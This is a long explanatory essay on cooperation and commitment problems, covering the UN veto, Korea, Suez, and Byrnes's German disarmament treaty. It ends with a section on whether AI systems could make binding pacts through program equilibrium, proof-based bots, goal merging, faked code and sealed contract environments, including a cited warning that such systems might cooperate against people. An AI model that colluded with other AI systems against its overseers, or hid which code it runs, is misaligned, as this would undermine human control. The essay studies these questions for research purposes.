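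In *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, the economist Johann Caro-Burnett (2020) drops the assumption that members are alike and models unequal countries that can act together, keep the status quo or leave. Under some conditions, the best arrangement gives votes only to a group of founders and a changing selection of other countries, much like the Security Council. The resemblance comes partly from his assumptions that only the founders' welfare counts and that unwelcome decisions hurt founders more than other countries. His model offers a reason why five great powers would design such a body, but it would have given the small states at San Francisco little reason to welcome it.

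### Korea, with one power absent

The Security Council worked without a Soviet veto for seven months in 1950. On 13 January it rejected, by six votes to three with two abstentions, a Soviet proposal to unseat the Nationalist Chinese delegate, whose government by then held little more than Taiwan. Yakov Malik, the Soviet delegate, walked out and did not return until August.

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. That day the Security Council voted nine to none, with Yugoslavia abstaining, to call on the North to withdraw. On 27 June it recommended that UN members help the South repel the attack. That resolution passed with seven votes, the minimum required, from the United States, Britain, France, Nationalist China, Cuba, Ecuador and Norway. Yugoslavia voted against, and Egypt and India did not take part. On 7 July the Council recommended putting the forces under an American commander.

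Moscow called these decisions illegal because a permanent member had not concurred. The other members treated an absence like an abstention. Malik came back on 1 August, when it was the Soviet Union's turn to preside. In September he vetoed an American resolution condemning North Korea, and on 30 November he vetoed one calling on China to withdraw its troops. The other ten members were the same as in June, so comparing the votes before and after his return is about as close as diplomatic history comes to a controlled comparison of the two rules.

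It is less clear how much the June vote changed. Truman announced at midday on 27 June that American aircraft and ships would support the South, and the Security Council voted that night. American troops would probably have fought in Korea without the vote. The Council's recommendation made it easier for other governments to join them, and fifteen sent combat troops.

In August Stalin wrote to Klement Gottwald, the Czechoslovak president, that the absence was deliberate. He claimed it had made the decisions illegitimate and left the Americans free to commit more "stupidities". He may have been covering up a blunder, since he was writing after the event to an ally who wanted an explanation. Malik's return is better evidence of how the absence was harming Soviet interests. The Soviet Union never tried a long boycott of the Security Council again.

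### Moving the question to another body

Once Malik was back, the Americans looked for a place to vote where nobody had a veto. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, proposed using the General Assembly, which adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution on 3 November 1950 by 52 votes to 5, with two abstentions. Under the resolution, if disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Security Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter at once and recommend joint measures, including armed force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If the Assembly is not in session, any seven members of the Security Council (nine today) can call it together within 24 hours. This is a procedural vote, so no one can veto it.

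The Soviet side objected that the Charter reserves action to the Security Council. Acheson answered that the Assembly would only make recommendations. This limit made the resolution easier to defend in law but much weaker in practice. In February 1951 the Assembly found that China had committed aggression in Korea, and in May it recommended an embargo on arms and strategic goods, but the war went on for two more years.

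The Assembly held its first two emergency sessions in the same week in 1956. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October, by secret arrangement with Britain and France, who wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal. The next day Britain and France vetoed an American resolution calling for Israel's withdrawal. On 31 October the Security Council voted seven to two to call the Assembly into session. The Soviet Union voted in favour, although it had called the procedure illegal six years earlier. On 2 November the Assembly urged a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5. Britain, France and Israel voted against, as did Australia and New Zealand, which had led the campaign against the veto in 1945.

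Britain and France landed troops anyway, then stopped on 6 November and had left by Christmas. A United Nations force replaced them.

On 4 November, the day before the Suez landings, Soviet tanks entered Budapest to crush a new Hungarian government. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution, and the other members sent the question to the Assembly. The Assembly called for a Soviet withdrawal by 50 votes to 8, with 15 abstentions, but the Soviet troops stayed.

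Britain and France obeyed an Assembly vote and the Soviet Union ignored one, within weeks of each other and under the same procedure. The difference was mostly due to American pressure. The United States was angry with its allies and blocked the financial help Britain needed to defend the pound. No country had comparable leverage over the Soviet Union, and none would go to war over Hungary. The votes did help Britain and France by giving them a United Nations force to hand over to, which made it easier to leave without admitting defeat. But a great power that did not depend on the majority could ignore its recommendations.

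### Acting with a smaller group

A majority blocked in one body can also act outside it, and that prospect may persuade a government not to use its veto. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models a superpower that can act alone or with an ally. Being able to act outside the Council helps the superpower reach agreements that another member would otherwise veto, though usually not the ones it would like best. If the other members are unsure whether it would act, it can end up acting unilaterally when everyone would have preferred to avoid that.

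A variation on the first example shows why. Suppose the dispute concerns a third country, where the majority can act without the organisation's consent. Acting would bring the settlement to 6, but the majority would lose 2 points in money and lives. Its total loss would be 3, compared with 4 at present, so its threat to act is believable. The great power would lose 5. Both sides would therefore prefer any agreed settlement between 4 and 6 to the majority acting alone. At 5, for example, the majority would lose 2 and the great power would lose 4.

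But the great power may think the others are bluffing. If it vetoes 5 and they give up, it loses only 2, so it expects to do better by vetoing whenever it thinks the chance that they will act is below two-thirds. If it guesses wrong, the settlement is 6, and each side is a point worse off than under the agreement it could have had.

Syria in 2013 illustrates this mechanism. Russia and China had vetoed three resolutions on the civil war there. After the Syrian army used poison gas near Damascus that August, the United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks Russia agreed to a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and the Security Council endorsed it. Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013), a post written before the plan reached the Council, described the episode as an example of Voeten's argument. The result was also far from what Washington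 wanted, since the Syrian government survived. The threat's effect is hard to judge because Congress showed little sign of approving the strikes.

In the 1940s the Western governments made more lasting use of smaller groups. In a June 1948 resolution, the Senate called for restraint in using the veto and encouraged regional defence pacts. The permanent members never agreed to such restraint, but twelve governments signed the North Atlantic Treaty within ten months. They based the treaty on the right of self-defence because Moscow could have vetoed enforcement by a regional body.

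NATO's members did not adopt majority voting among themselves. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, each decides for itself what action it "deems necessary" when another is attacked. They kept a unanimity rule but excluded the Soviet Union. It offered to join in March 1954, and the Western powers declined. As a member, it would have blocked the alliance's decisions as it had blocked the Security Council's.

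Majority voting would have led to much the same result in Germany, perhaps a few months earlier. In December 1947, Bevin, Bidault and Marshall could have outvoted Molotov, but the Soviet army would still have held the eastern zone. From February 1948, Britain, France and the United States met in London with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, without the Soviet Union, and planned a West German state. In March the Soviet commander walked out of the Allied Control Council, through which the four powers were supposed to govern Germany by unanimous decision. In June the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. By October 1949 there were two German states.

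### A narrower veto

The critics can answer most of this well, because they had not asked for majority rule on everything. The amendment that failed at San Francisco would have removed the veto only from decisions on peaceful settlement. In the first example, a great power stays as long as its defeats add up to less than two steps. If each commission of inquiry moved matters a quarter of a step against it, it could lose seven such votes and still be better off staying.

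The great powers did tolerate many decisions they opposed. The Soviet Union stayed in the United Nations after losing the votes on Iran's complaint, after the General Assembly sent observers to Greece, and after the president of the Security Council overruled its objection over Laos in 1959. Britain and France stayed after the Suez crisis.

But great powers have sometimes walked out of bodies where they could be outvoted. Malik's boycott, the only long one by a permanent member, followed a defeat on a procedural question that the Soviet Union could not veto. France withdrew its delegation from the General Assembly in September 1955 when members voted 28 to 27 merely to discuss Algeria, which France regarded as part of its own territory. It returned in November after the Assembly dropped the subject. Great powers have also left United Nations agencies that decide by majority. The Soviet Union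 stopped taking part in the World Health Organization in 1949 and came back in 1957. The United States left UNESCO, the organisation for education, science and culture, at the end of 1984, and Britain followed a year later. A great power gives up much less by leaving an agency than by leaving the United Nations itself, so these departures show only that a great power will leave when it has little to lose.

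A narrower veto might also have achieved less than Evatt hoped. When the General Assembly sent its observers to Greece in 1947, Albania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia would not let them in, and the Soviet Union and Poland refused to take the seats reserved for them. Those three neighbors would probably also have kept out a commission that the Security Council sent over a Soviet objection. Yugoslavia stopped helping the guerrillas in 1949, after Tito's quarrel with Stalin.

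The instructions that governments gave their delegations in May and June 1945 would be the best evidence on whether everyone would still have joined under the narrower veto. If Moscow told Gromyko not to sign a charter without a veto on investigations, Evatt could not have got what he was asking for. If Moscow was as willing to give up that veto as it was the veto on discussion, the other great powers rejected a better rule that they could have had. The other powers' own papers matter just as much, because Connally's threat at San Francisco covered the whole voting formula.

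## Could any great power make a promise the others believed?

A voting rule determines which agreements a body can adopt, but it cannot make governments keep them. A treaty on Germany would eventually have required the Soviet Union to withdraw an army in return for promises about what the United States, Britain and a future German government would do for decades. The Western powers would have had to rely in the same way on Stalin and his successors. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it later.

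### A deal both sides want

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. They can also fight, which lowers each state's payoff by 0.1 and gives the winner the prize in both years. One state is declining. It would win a fight with probability 0.6 this year but only 0.1 next year.

Fighting now gives the declining state 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 on average. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. Next year a fight would bring it 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0, so the rising state will have no reason to offer it anything. Peace therefore gives the declining state at most 1 over the two years, less than the 1.1 it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

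| What happens | Declining state gets | Rising state gets |
|---|---|---|
| They fight this year | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Peace, with nothing to hold the rising state to a promise | At most 1 | At least 1 |
| Peace, with a 0.6 to 0.4 split in both years | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Both states would prefer the split to war. The rising state would gladly promise it, but next year it could keep everything and the declining state couldn't stop it. The declining state can foresee this, so it fights, even if it doesn't think its rival is wicked and isn't wrong about anything. The rising state ends up with 0.7 because it is free to break its promise. If it could guarantee the declining state all of this year's prize and a little over 0.1 of next year's, it would avoid the war and keep nearly 0.9.

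The result depends on a large shift in power and fairly small losses from war. If the declining state still had a 0.2 chance of winning next year, it could expect 0.1 from fighting then, so the rising state would have to offer it that much, and peace would be worth as much as war. Raising the losses from fighting from 0.1 to 0.2 has the same effect.

The American political scientist James Fearon put the argument in general form in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be a peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why sensible governments fail to reach one. One reason is that they hide what they know. In 1904 Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance against Russia if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain of winning. Japan could not correct them, because the Russians would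 not have believed a bare claim of strength, and explaining it would have given away the war plan.

Commitment problems can arise even when states hide nothing from each other. Fearon described three kinds. In the first, whichever side attacks first gains so much that neither can credibly promise to hold back. The second is preventive war, as in the example. In the third, the states are dividing something that will make its owner stronger, so whoever gives way now will be weaker in every later negotiation. Powell (2006) warned that "commitment problem" could become a catch-all label that explains nothing, and traced all three kinds to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

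Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that these models predict that a rising state will keep the peace, since it gains by waiting, but Germany and Japan were rising when they went to war. The United States is also hard to fit to the models. It had an advantage to lose, since it alone had atomic bombs until August 1949, yet it did not attack. When the secretary of the navy publicly suggested a war for peace in August 1950, Truman's administration disowned him. The United States probably held back because it would have lost far more from a war in Europe than it stood to gain.

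In Germany, though, each side could secure a share without fighting, by keeping its army where it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a united and disarmed Germany would be worth 0.5 to each side, and a divided one 0.4, because division is wasteful and dangerous. If the armies left and Germany then joined one side, it would be worth nothing to the other. A government that puts the chance of losing Germany this way at *s* can expect 0.5 × (1 − *s*) from unity, which is less than 0.4 when *s* is above 0.2. Division would then be the better choice even for a government that sincerely preferred unity.

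### Why a long future can delay agreement

The usual remedy for mistrust is the prospect of many future dealings, which also makes outvoted members comply in Maggi and Morelli's model. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted this but pointed out that states have to agree on a deal before they can keep it. In his model, two states must choose between two treaties, and each holds out for the one it prefers until one state gives way. They then carry out the treaty, and either may be tempted to cheat.

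Suppose two states can choose between two treaties. One gives the first state 0.6 a year and the second 0.4, and the other reverses the shares. Without a treaty, each state loses 0.1 a year. A state that cheats gets 1.5 a year until the other notices and ends the cooperation for good. If both states discount the future at 10 per cent a year, either treaty will hold as long as cheating is noticed within about three years and nine months. If they are more patient and discount it at 2 per cent, either treaty will hold even if cheating goes unnoticed for almost nineteen years.

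It also makes the treaty slower to reach. If neither state gives way at the start, the average wait for an agreement in Fearon's model is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*))),

where *x* and *y* are what a state gets from its better and its worse treaty, *r* is the discount rate, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the yearly costs of having no treaty. With these numbers the states wait two years on average at a discount rate of 10 per cent and ten years at 2 per cent. A patient state loses little by waiting, and it gains more by winning, because the better treaty will last. Low costs of going without a treaty lengthen the wait as well, which fits the position of both sides in Germany.

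The model is rough. It allows only two treaties, although Fearon acknowledged that negotiators can usually settle on something in between. In some of its outcomes, one state gives way at once. But Stalin described the same process to Marshall in April 1947, predicting that the powers would compromise after they had worn themselves out.

Fearon's main historical case is the arms race of the 1950s. The Americans would not sign an arms treaty without inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviets did not believe the inspectors would refrain from spying. When Harriman, by then President Kennedy's negotiator, denied that they would spy, Khrushchev compared them to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese. The 1963 ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere avoided this problem because each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance and resume its own tests in reply. Satellites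 later let each side check compliance with the 1972 missile agreements without inspectors.

Fearon, however, doubts that mistrust was the greater obstacle. In June 1955 Dulles, who had resisted a compromise in London ten years earlier and was now secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not go on matching American arms production and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He was holding out for better terms. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon used, concluded that most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could get. A government may therefore reject an offer because it distrusts the other side, expects a better offer, or does not want an agreement, and its public statements may be the same in each case.

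Fearon argues that governments do not bargain seriously over deals they think nobody could enforce, so the negotiations historians can study will usually be those in which enforcement was the smaller difficulty. Deadlines also matter. In the Kennedy Round trade talks, the main concessions came only when the American government's negotiating authority was about to expire in 1967. Byrnes had set a deadline for the five peace treaties in 1946, but nobody set one for Germany.

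### Byrnes's treaty

The United States had a poor record on promises about Germany. In 1919 France gave up its demand to detach the Rhineland, the German territory on its border, partly because Britain and the United States signed treaties promising to defend France against German attack. The Senate never voted on the American treaty, and the British one, which depended on it, lapsed. At Yalta, Roosevelt told Stalin that Congress was unlikely to keep American troops in Europe for much more than two years after the war.

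In January 1945 Vandenberg proposed in the Senate that the main allies sign a treaty to keep Germany disarmed, so that the Soviet Union would have no need to surround itself with states it controlled. Because he was a leading Republican, the idea had some chance of passing the Senate.

Byrnes proposed a treaty on Germany to Molotov on 20 September 1945, in the second week of the London session. According to Bohlen, who was present, Byrnes recalled Stalin's remarks at Yalta that Germany had twice attacked Russia through Poland in twenty-five years, and that the United States might go home again as it had after the last war. He asked whether the Soviet government would like the four powers to sign a treaty to keep Germany demilitarised for twenty or twenty-five years. If so, he would recommend it to Truman, whose first reaction had been favourable, and they would both recommend it to Congress.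 Molotov could not speak for his government but personally thought it "a very interesting idea". He then complained that the Americans opposed the Soviet Union in every way, and spent the rest of the meeting on the American note about Romania.

Molotov's report to Stalin the next day was warmer. He thought they should support the treaty without showing too much zeal, provided that the Americans gave some ground in the Balkans. Pechatnov published Stalin's answers. The first told Molotov to take no further initiative and to say that he was waiting to hear from Moscow. The second, on 22 September, attributed four aims to Byrnes:

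1. to draw Soviet attention away from the Far East, where the United States was behaving like Japan's future friend;
2. to get formal Soviet consent to an American role in Europe equal to the Soviet one, so that the United States and Britain could then take Europe's future into their own hands;
3. to reduce the value of the alliances that the Soviet Union already had with European states;
4. to undercut the alliances it might later make with Romania, Finland and others.

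Stalin admitted that it would be hard to reject a pact against Germany. He told Molotov to ask for a pact against Japan first, or at the same time, and to refuse to sign one without the other. Pechatnov doubts that Stalin expected to get both. Byrnes promised only to think about a pact against Japan, and the London session ended soon afterwards.

The treaty seemed to revive that winter. Byrnes said that Stalin had endorsed the idea when they met in Moscow in December. Early in 1946 Byrnes sent the other three governments a draft of a twenty-five-year treaty, and the ministers took it up when they met in Paris on 25 April. Bevin and Bidault supported him, while Molotov neither accepted nor refused.

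In late May the Soviet leadership asked thirty-eight senior party, government and military officials for their written opinions. Almost all of them advised rejecting the treaty, arguing that it was meant to push the Soviet Union out of Germany. Only Ivan Maisky and Nikolai Novikov of the foreign ministry disagreed, and even they had strong reservations and wanted to rewrite much of it. The near-unanimity is weak evidence of the officials' own views, because Stalin had settled the main lines of the answer eight months earlier.

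Their reasons differed. Zhukov warned that the Americans would ask for one withdrawal after another. Litvinov, Molotov's predecessor as foreign minister, regarded the offer as propaganda. He wrote that if it appeared to give the Soviet Union full security against Germany and Japan, many of the Soviet claims and actions that had caused quarrels with the West "would lose their meaning", which was the effect Vandenberg had wanted.

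Solomon Lozovsky, one of Molotov's deputies, predicted that the occupation zones would be abolished, Soviet troops would leave, and the Americans would dominate the economy of a reunited Germany. He expected Germany then to rearm and, within a few years, to join the United States and Britain in a war against the Soviet Union.

Molotov did not give these reasons in Paris, where he objected publicly in July that the draft neglected reparations and the building of democracy in Germany. Before he spoke, Stalin had removed a sentence from Molotov's text saying that the occupation would be unnecessary once the Soviet Union was sure of its reparations. Stalin explained that they could not yet let the delivery of reparations limit the occupation. Molotov also wanted a longer treaty, and the Americans agreed to forty years.

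The Americans had less to lose than the Soviets. Pechatnov notes that Washington thought it could not lose by offering the treaty, since a refusal would cast doubt on Moscow's professed fear of Germany. That September Truman told an adviser that Stalin's bluff had been called. The same month, Byrnes tried to make the American promise more convincing by telling an audience in Stuttgart that American troops would stay in Germany as long as any other country's occupation army did. In New York that December the ministers postponed the German question to their Moscow session. Marshall offered the treaty again there, but Soviet additions about the Ruhr and German industry defeated it.

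### Disbelief or refusal

If Stalin refused the treaty because he thought the Americans would break it, then the deadlock over Germany was a commitment problem, and a stronger guarantee might have made a settlement possible. If he believed the promise but did not want what it offered, then the realists are right that the two sides had incompatible aims, and no guarantee would have helped.

Stalin's four suspicions point to the second reading. Three concern the Americans staying involved in Europe and the treaty making Soviet alliances look unnecessary. None is that the United States would sign the treaty and then go home. Byrnes had aimed his offer at Stalin's fear of an American withdrawal, but by September 1945, in Pechatnov's view, Stalin expected the Americans to leave soon and did not want to share Europe with them. Litvinov similarly objected that a guarantee would leave the Soviet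 Union without an excuse for things it wanted anyway.

Lozovsky's forecast fits the first reading better. He thought signing the treaty would help bring about a Germany rearming under American sponsorship, which would mean the treaty had failed completely. Zhukov's worry falls between the two readings. The treaty would not itself have obliged Soviet troops to leave, but it would have made their presence harder to justify in the next negotiation. This is Fearon's third kind of commitment problem, in which a concession weakens whoever makes it, so Zhukov could expect to regret the treaty even if he believed the other powers would keep it.

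A government that doubts a promise usually asks for something to back it up, and some of the Soviet counter-demands seem to fit that pattern. Reparations, once delivered, would not depend on anyone's good faith, and a share in running the Ruhr would have let Soviet officials see for themselves whether German factories were making weapons. A forty-year promise is also firmer than a twenty-five-year one. But the pact against Japan had nothing to do with whether the Americans would keep their word about Germany, and Stalin's deletion shows that he wanted to keep his army in Germany even with the reparations assured. The documents suggest that in 1945 he mostly did not want the treaty, and that by 1946 real fear of what might follow had strengthened his refusal.

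The Western governments had their own reasons to doubt Soviet promises. Stalin had agreed at Yalta to free elections in the countries the Allies liberated, and his troops stayed in Iran past the date set by treaty. In June 1946, a few weeks after writing his opinion on Byrnes's treaty, Litvinov told an American journalist, Richard Hottelet, that if the West gave in to Soviet demands, it would soon face more. Hottelet published the remark in a newspaper only after Litvinov's death.

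The two sides could trust each other when they moved at the same time. In November 1945 Truman proposed that American and Soviet troops leave Czechoslovakia together by 1 December. Stalin agreed, and both armies left on schedule. Neither government had to go first, and each could see what the other was doing. But the exchange favoured the Soviet Union. American troops remained across the border in Bavaria, but Soviet troops were stationed in several of Czechoslovakia's other neighbours and far outnumbered the Americans. When the Communists took power in Prague in February 1948, the United States could do little about it. A simultaneous withdrawal from Germany would have favoured the Soviet Union in the same way, on a much larger scale.

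The Americans later made their promise to defend Western Europe believable by stationing troops there. In 1951, after a long argument in the Senate, Truman sent four more divisions. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), used the small Western garrison in Berlin to explain how such forces work. The garrison could not have stopped the Soviet army, but its soldiers would have died trying, and after that Washington could hardly have stayed out of the war. American troops in Germany could have backed a promise to keep the country disarmed in the same way, by making it hard for Washington to ignore rearmament. But this would have kept an American army in the middle of Europe for decades, which was close to what Stalin feared in his second suspicion.

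## Could AI systems bind themselves to one another more firmly?

Governments have to judge one another's promises from troops, treaties and speeches, because no one can look inside a government and see what it will do in ten years. A computer program, however, can read another program's code before either acts. Some researchers therefore think AI systems could escape the commitment problem that troubled governments after 1945, by reading one another's code, relying on having the same design, or merging their goals into one. Others expect the same problems to return, because it is hard to check which code is running, developers can retrain a system, and partners can grow in power at different speeds.

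In an AI coalition, two or more AI systems with different goals act together for a shared purpose. A system's "goal" here means only the outcome that its behaviour reliably promotes, and implies nothing about feelings. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues suggest that systems far more capable than people might cooperate more easily than people do, because they could communicate faster, examine one another's inner workings, or reason better about decisions. The researchers warn that two such systems might both do better by working together against people.

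### Programs that read each other

The standard version of the idea comes from Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Two people each write a program, and a computer runs both programs in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, the game Jervis used to explain why victorious allies fall out. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. A program that simply picks an action should defect, since it then gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

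But a program can also read the other program's text and compare it with its own. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. The table shows how it does against four opponents.

| Opponent | What happens | Matching program gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identical copy | Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| A program that always defects | Both defect | 1 | 1 |
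| A program that always cooperates | Only the matching program defects | 5 | 0 |
| A copy with one extra space in its text | Both defect | 1 | 1 |

If both people submit the matching program, each gets 3. If one submits something else, the other person's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, a stable outcome of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In Maggi and Morelli's model, a member kept its word only because it valued later rounds. Here the punishment comes in the same round as the betrayal, so even a player who cares nothing about the future has a reason to cooperate.

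The matching program makes a conditional commitment, a binding promise to act in a certain way if the other party is bound in return. People make such promises too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites legal contracts, which bind each side only if the other is bound, and shops' promises to match any competitor's price, which leave competitors little reason to cut theirs. Britain's 1919 guarantee to France was also conditional, since it depended on the American one. Tennenholtz's programs differ in that each can check, before it acts, whether the other is bound.

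His result also covers unequal bargains. The same method can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it to, which is 1 in this game. Suppose one program always cooperates and the other cooperates at random half the time. The first gets 3 half the time and 0 the rest, for an average of 1.5, while the second averages 4. Both do better than 1, so two programs that check each other's texts can enforce this lopsided deal as firmly as the equal one. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Reading code therefore lets the players keep a bargain, but they still have to agree on which one, and Fearon found that negotiators may hold out longer when they expect an agreement to last.

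Two copies of the same system might not need to compare texts. If they face the same choice and reason the same way, they will choose alike, so they can only get 3 each or 1 each, and both should cooperate. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport made a similar argument about rational people in the 1960s, and it remains controversial among decision theorists. The argument for copies fails if they have different information or different jobs.

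### Cooperation by proof

The last row of the table shows the weakness of matching texts. Two otherwise identical programs will defect against each other if one has an extra space, and so will two programs that follow the same rule in different programming languages. A programmer could add a list of approved texts, but would then have to decide beforehand which programs to trust.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison with a search for a proof. Its program, FairBot, reads the other program's code and cooperates only if it can prove, in a standard system of arithmetic, that the other will cooperate with it. As long as that system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

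It is less obvious what two FairBots do when each is waiting for a proof about the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Cooperation wins, by the following steps:

1. Each FairBot's code guarantees that it will cooperate if there is a proof that the other one cooperates.
2. A proof that both cooperate would include a proof about each of them, so each would find what it was looking for and cooperate.
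3. The system of arithmetic can therefore prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever such a system can prove that a claim would be true if it were provable, it can prove the claim itself.
5. So a proof that both cooperate exists, and each FairBot finds it and cooperates.

This works between FairBots in different programming languages. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, earning 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a fault, so they designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects before cooperating with it. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators, so members of a PrudentBot coalition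 would cooperate with one another and take advantage of outsiders that cooperate unconditionally.

Real computers cannot search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that two FairBots with a limit on their search still cooperate if the limit is high enough. With a low limit, they find no proof and defect. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

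Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simpler repair. His program cooperates with some small probability. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would act against it and does the same. If the probability is 5 per cent, two such programs simulate each other about twenty levels deep on average before one level cooperates without simulating further, and each level above then copies that cooperation. A program that always defects against this one gets 5 in one case out of twenty and 1 in the rest, or 1.2 on average, far less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer programs of this sort because they treat opponents that behave alike the same way, even when the opponents' code differs.

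Barasz and colleagues did not claim to show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. Their setting assumes that the players can exchange code with perfect reliability, and the proofs might take impossibly long to find. They also left open what happens with more than two players. If three programs must agree by majority how to divide a prize or else lose it, they face a bargaining problem that proof of good faith will not solve. The four powers in Germany faced a harder version of that problem, because all four had to agree.

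Present-day AI systems pose a further difficulty because they are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers with no readable meaning. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say they think this is why program equilibrium has stayed largely theoretical. They had language models write their strategies as ordinary code, which other language models could read and respond to. But a reader still has to trust that the network will keep following the code it wrote.

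### One goal in place of two

In *trade or merge?*, a 2008 message to a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that AI systems might do better to merge than to trade. He compared them to companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what the other side hides. Merging avoids some of this, but the merged company has to control managers who may have other aims. Two AI systems could avoid that problem too by building a third system to pursue a weighted average of their goals and handing over everything they own to it. They could inspect the new system as they built it, which may be easier than checking what an existing partner is running.

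Suppose the first system's goal has a weight of 0.6 and the second's has 0.4, and the merged system can choose between three plans.

| Plan | Score on the first goal | Score on the second goal | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything for the first goal | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Use everything for the second goal | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Carry out a joint project | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |

The merged system chooses the joint project. Both systems gain if they would have scored 5 and 3 by acting separately. The weights also protect the weaker party, because they stay fixed after the merger. Unlike the declining state in the two-period example, that party no longer faces a rising partner.

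A merger can fail when the systems have no joint project. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai imagined one system that wants paperclips and another that wants staples, each satisfied only if it gets 60 per cent of the available material, so only one can succeed. If the merged system gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and staples 0.4, it will always make paperclips, and the staple system gets nothing. The staple system would rather fight if it had a 40 per cent chance of winning.

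Both systems might accept a merged system that drew lots, giving paperclips a 60 per cent chance and staples 40 per cent, since this would spare them the damage of a fight. But if the merged goal weights paperclips at 0.6 and staples at 0.4, certain paperclips score 0.6, while the lottery scores only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The builders would therefore need a system that keeps to the lottery against its own goal, which standard decision theory counts as irrational. Dai concluded that the standard definition of rationality needed expanding. The example also shows that a weighted average can be a bad deal for the partner with the smaller weight.

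### Is the code on show the code that runs?

A system can show its partner a cooperative program while running another. Suppose both systems in the prisoner's dilemma show the matching program, but one of them plans to defect. The faker gets 5 if its partner doesn't notice, and 1 if its partner notices and defects too. An honest system would get 3, so faking does worse on average only if inspection catches it more than half the time. Inspection has to be more reliable when a lone defector could gain more. If the defector could get 100, inspection would have to catch about 98 per cent of fakes.

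Lewis Hammond and colleagues surveyed the subject in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems. They accept that programs could in theory build trust by reading each other's code, but note that the method "has yet to find practical applications". They suggest keeping cryptographic records of what a system has done, and test-running a partner's code before dealing with it.

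One solution is to control what a partner can do, whatever code it runs. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) designed a sealed environment, the Airlock, which holds the money or documents a contract covers. An AI agent inside can access them only through the Airlock's tools, and with every request it must supply a proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and refuses the request if the proof fails.

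In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may spend at most 2,000 euros, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee. It pays the agency once the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place, and refunds the family after thirty days if they are not. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but cannot prove that the hotel has the required rating.

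Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold for any agent, however hostile. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and its description of how the outside world responds. They also rely on remote attestation, in which a computer sends a signed report of the software it is running, so they must place some trust in whoever made the hardware. So far the design binds one agent under one contract. It also works only for things that the parties can put in the Airlock's custody, which is easier with a passport or a payment than with an army.

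### Promises that a developer can rewrite

An honest AI system may still be unable to make promises about next year, because the company that made it can retrain it. Roosevelt had the same difficulty when he told Stalin that he could not bind Congress. Lin and colleagues describe a version of this problem in training, where each system keeps changing, so its partners may be responding to a strategy it no longer uses.

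Developers have good reasons to keep this power. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, an online essay, considers AI systems that allow people to shut them down or change how they work. Such a system could hardly merge with one that does not allow this, since the merged system would have to either allow it or not. Features that make an AI system safer for its owners can therefore make it a less reliable ally, which may reassure people who fear AI coalitions.

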